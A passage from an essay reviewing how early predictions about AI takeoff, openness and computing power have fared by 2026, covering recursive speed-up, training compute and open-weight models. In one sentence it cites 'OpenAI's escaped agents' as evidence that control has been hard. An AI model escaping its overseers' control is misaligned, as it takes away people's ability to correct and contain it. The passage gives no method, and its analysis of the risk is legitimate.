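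Progress could also speed up. If AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it, as Amodei says, it may be starting to speed up its own development, which is the mechanism Yudkowsky described to Horgan in 2016. The employees who signed the July statement asked for a global effort against this possibility. But some kinds of research may be harder to automate than others, and the slowest could hold up the rest, at least for a while.

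The verdict could therefore change quickly, but the record rules out the prediction that people would get no warning before AI became powerful. They have had several years of warning, and the heads of the leading companies were alarmed enough to call for a slowdown.

Alexander thought the founders' plan for openness made the most sense if takeoff was slow and control was easy. So far takeoff has been fairly slow, but control hasn't been easy, as OpenAI's escaped agents show. This is the only combination he didn't discuss, and the one in which the effect of openness is hardest to judge.

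### Garages and data centres

The early critics' clearest mistake was paying too little attention to computing power, as Alexander has since conceded. Bostrom was more careful, leaving open whether hardware or ideas would limit developers, and therefore how much a "guy in a garage" could achieve.

The early predictions were partly right about ideas. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 21 trillion trillion operations. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about a fifth as many to train an open-weight model released in December 2025, which scored 146 to GPT-4's 126. Better methods, some of them published, had greatly reduced the computation needed to reach a given ability.

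But even a fifth as much computation is still out of reach for someone in a garage. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 133 years to train DeepSeek's model. The strongest open-weight models come from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Amazon. Two master's students could reproduce GPT-2 in 2019, but no similarly small team has reproduced a leading model of 2026.

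Hibbard and Christiano saw this more clearly at the time, since both had stressed the need for computing power when they replied to the critics.

Alexander was closer to the truth about scale itself, since making models bigger did work very well. But he wrote as if simulating ten times as many neurons meant changing one line of code, whereas in practice it has meant raising billions of dollars and building data centres. That expense is probably one reason takeoff has been gradual. It is also why OpenAI needed investors, which hardly any of its early critics predicted.

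Small groups matter in 2026 as users of AI rather than as its developers. Someone who could never train GLM-5.3 can download it and spend $1,000 on an attack. The American government has so far accepted this risk. Mozilla reports that it debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one.
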